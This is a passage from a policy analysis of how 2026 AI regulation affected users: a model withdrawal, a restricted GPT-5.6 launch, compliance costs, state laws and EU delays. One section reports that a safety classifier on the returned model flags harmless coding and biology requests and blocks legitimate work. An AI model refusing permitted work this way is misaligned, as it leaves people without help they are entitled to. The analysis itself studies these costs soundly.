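*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) provides the best evidence on what users did instead. It compares 297 programmers who used Fable 5 during its first three days with 8,908 who used the older Claude Opus 4.8 and never used Fable 5. The study counts pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and checks whether they were merged (accepted) within a week.

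Before the suspension, 82.3 per cent of the first group's Claude-assisted pull requests named Fable 5. During the suspension, 74.6 per cent named Opus 4.8, and the programmers' total output stayed at about five pull requests a day. Access to Fable 5 raised the share merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Losing the model therefore probably meant that, of every hundred pull requests, at most about four fewer were merged within a week.

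This suggests a small loss, but the measure is crude. More than 90 per cent of the group's pull requests were already being merged before Fable 5 came out, so there was little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019, 95 per cent had been merged by the person who opened them. Merge rates also don't measure how good the code was or how long it took to write. Hua suspects that programmers mostly give AI tasks that the older model could already do. People with harder problems may have lost more, and the study doesn't cover people who used Fable 5 for anything but code.

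The loss was also small because a close substitute was available. The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, and Opus 4.8 was only about 11 points behind Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a standard coding test. An order that removed every model of similar strength would have hurt consumers much more.

Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, reports that businesses around the world reconsidered their dependence on American AI after the shutdown. The Chinese company Zhipu launched an open model, GLM-5.2, the day after the shutdown. A government can't recall a model that customers have downloaded to their own computers, so a shutdown gives customers a reason to choose open models, including ones beyond the regulator's reach. It is unclear how many customers switched.

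### A launch held back

OpenAI's customers were less severely affected. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said two White House offices had asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release.

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for June 26 but began with a limited preview. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, approved organizations could use the model through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, or connect their own software to it, but it wasn't yet in ChatGPT. Xinhua's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 AI model family* (2026) reports that the general release came on July 9.

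A late launch is easier on users than a withdrawal, since nobody has yet built their work around the product. But this one gave businesses on the approved list a head start. A startup that no AI law covers, and that wasn't on the list, might have been competing with one of them. OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and businesses.

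President Trump's executive order of June 2 described the government's framework as voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that the action against Anthropic made the framework voluntary in name only, because other developers could see what might happen to them. Conner also worries that officials could secretly favour one company, or even one political party, when they decide who gets a model early. In October, his *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out that the government still hadn't published the framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

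That secrecy also hurts customers. A business can plan for a fixed two-week review, but not for the chance that its main software tool will disappear on a Friday evening. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system "arbitrary" and "post-hoc" for this reason. Transformer and Anthropic want a law that sets out when the government may block an unsafe release. Neither objects to the government having that power.

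### A more restricted product

Fable 5 returned with a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks those it classes as risky. The classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, which then go to Opus 4.8. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports complaints about restricted coding and blocked biology questions within days of the return. In the two weeks after the return, only 26.9 per cent of the pull requests from Hua's group named Fable 5. The restrictions may be one reason, but usage limits or satisfaction with Opus 4.8 could also explain this.

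Developers imposed some restrictions themselves. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked because it believed the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. An update on August 7 cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. Before the update, a doctor at the hospital who asked Fable 5 to interpret a lab result might have got an answer from the weaker model. Even after it, drug researchers couldn't use Fable 5 for much of their professional work.

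Anthropic also restricted help with building frontier models, at first without telling users when it did so. Fortune (2026) reports that the company apologized, made the restriction visible, and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the filter. Those false alarms could affect a student who was only trying to learn how large models work.

Consumers can also lose privacy. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. That was the company's own policy, but a law that made developers responsible for misuse would push others towards similar policies, even if it never mentioned consumers.

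### Do compliance costs raise prices?

Price changes that seem to result from regulation can have other causes. After Fable 5 returned, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it, and Anthropic planned to charge separately for it after July 7. According to Willison (2026), the company's original reason was a shortage of computing power. Anthropic then postponed the separate charge more than once, and Willison credits competition from GPT-5.6 for the extension to July 19. If that is right, holding back a model can also hurt rival companies' customers, who wait longer for better terms.

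Published estimates of compliance costs mostly concern other kinds of rules. A 2021 study funded by the European Commission and led by the think tank CEPS added up the staff time needed for each duty in the proposed AI Act. The Commission used the study to estimate that compliance for an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus up to €7,500 for checks. The Center for Data Innovation, whose parent organization receives money from technology companies, used the same research to predict a total cost of €31 billion over five years. Some of the study's researchers replied that this figure was exaggerated, partly because many companies would take some of the required steps anyway.

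The California Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that the commission proposed in a withdrawn ballot measure would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. If five companies split a bill of $50 million equally, each would pay $10 million a year. That is about 7 per cent of the $139 million in chip time for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but less than 1 per cent of a frontier research budget above $1 billion. For a company with 20 million paying customers, it comes to 50 cents per customer a year.

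Customers might not pay for a developer's fixed compliance costs, such as the cost of writing a required report. A fixed cost doesn't change the price that brings in the most profit, so a company already charging that price would gain nothing by raising it. Fixed costs matter more to a company deciding whether to enter the market, and could leave consumers with fewer products to choose from. A cost that rises with every request is more likely to reach customers. In Dean and Larsen's example disclosure, classifiers that detect misuse take about a fifth as much computing as answering customers does. A law requiring such classifiers could therefore affect prices more than one requiring a report.

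A delay can easily cost a developer more than the paperwork does. If a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a year, releasing it 13 days late would cost about $36 million in revenue.

### Has California's law affected products?

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and there seems to be no published estimate of its effect on prices or release dates, but a large effect would be hard to miss. Hua lists eight upgrades to Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models between February and September, and federal action, not SB 53, interrupted Fable 5 and delayed GPT-5.6. This fits the design of SB 53, which doesn't require developers to wait for approval before a release.

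The evidence is still weak. According to Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below the law's compute threshold, so they needed no report. Leading developers had also published similar reports, called system cards, before the law required any, so the law may have changed little about how they release models. There is also no good comparison group, because developers generally sell the same models at the same prices in California and Texas. A delay of a few days or a small price increase could have gone unnoticed.

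### What delayed AI products in Europe?

Europeans have often waited longer than Americans for AI products. The best-known delays mostly involve laws other than the AI Act, though critics of the Act sometimes cite the longer waits as a warning.

| Product | What happened | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023 | Privacy |
| Google's Bard | Reached the EU in July 2023, almost four months after its first release | Privacy |
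| Meta AI | Paused in June 2024; a limited version arrived in March 2025 | Privacy |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 image models | Licence excluded people and companies based in the EU from September 2024 | Mainly privacy, though Meta blamed unpredictable regulation in general |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in spring 2025, about five months after its American release | Competition |

All of these decisions came before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Companies may have acted partly in anticipation of those duties, but the cases can't show what burden the duties impose in practice. The companies' stated reasons also call for some caution, because a company that wants a law changed benefits from blaming it for a delay. Apple, for example, also needed time to add European languages.

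The Llama case shows how regulation can reduce the supply of open models. Meta's licence barred European startups from building on the image models, though Europeans could still use products built with them elsewhere. Frontier rules could have a similar effect if they made the original developer legally responsible for every later modification, since publishing a model's parameters would then carry more legal risk than selling access to it.

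### When a narrow law leaves consumers unprotected

A law that covers too little can also leave consumers unprotected. SB 53's safety framework concerns only catastrophes, so it doesn't address a chatbot that encourages one teenager to self-harm or a hiring program that rejects older applicants.

States deal with such harms through other laws. California requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and Illinois bars companies from offering therapy by AI alone. These laws apply to small companies as well as frontier developers, because a small company's chatbot can do the same harm to its users. If legislators took the promise to spare ordinary developers as a reason to exempt them from all AI rules, consumers would lose these protections.

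A federal law that regulates only developers could still harm consumers by overriding state laws that protect them. Critics of the Great American AI Act, the draft federal bill of June 2026, feared that it would put duties on a few frontier developers while displacing state protections. The main argument for overriding state law is that companies would otherwise have to follow up to fifty different sets of rules, which is hardest for small firms. The draft's override would last only three years, which reduces the risk to consumers.

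The argument for a single national rule is strongest for duties such as model reports, since one report can serve every state and fifty versions wouldn't protect anyone better. It is much weaker for chatbots and hiring, unless Congress replaces the state protections with equivalent ones. Three years is also a long time to go without protection that a state law would have provided. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this concern by letting states keep regulating how people use AI. Courts might still have to decide hard cases, such as whether a rule on what a chatbot may say to children regulates the chatbot's use or the training of the underlying model.

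### Which duties affect users most?

A simple model helps to compare the duties over time. Suppose that each month of AI progress makes the best available model worth $1 a month more to a user. If a rule makes every release d months late, the user is always d dollars a month worse off, and loses d × T over T months. If a rule instead slows progress by a fraction f, the gap keeps growing, and the loss over T months is

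f × T² / 2

A 13-day delay to every release would therefore cost the user about $5 in the first year. Halving the pace of progress would cost $36, and stopping it would cost $72. The $1 figure is invented, and the model leaves out the benefit of any harm the rule prevents, which could be far larger. But the model shows why a permanent ban on stronger models, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, would eventually cost users much more than even a long delay before each release.

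Limits on internal research would also slow progress, but they could improve current products. In the example based on Dean and Larsen's figures, more than twice as many chips serve customers, which might shorten waiting times or lower prices. A deployment lag wouldn't delay a new model's release to customers.

| Duty | Effect on users | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Probably very small | Weak: SB 53 has had no obvious effect, but nobody has a good comparison group |
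| Testing before release | A delay, with early access for some | Good for the 13-day delay to GPT-5.6, but little on what it cost users |
| Stricter safeguards | More refusals and weaker answers | Good that this happened with Fable 5, but poor on how many harmless requests it affected |
| Limits on internal research | Slower improvement, perhaps better service now | No direct evidence yet |
| Withdrawal | Immediate loss of a product people already use | Strong on who lost access, moderate for programmers' output, weak for everyone else |
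| Ban on stronger models | A loss that grows each year | No direct evidence |

Model withdrawals disrupt consumers the most in the short run. A predictable test before release could make them rarer, but testing alone doesn't guarantee this. The US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, yet still ordered the restrictions three days after launch. Users would gain more from a test if a model that passed could be recalled only when officials found a serious new danger and published their reasons.
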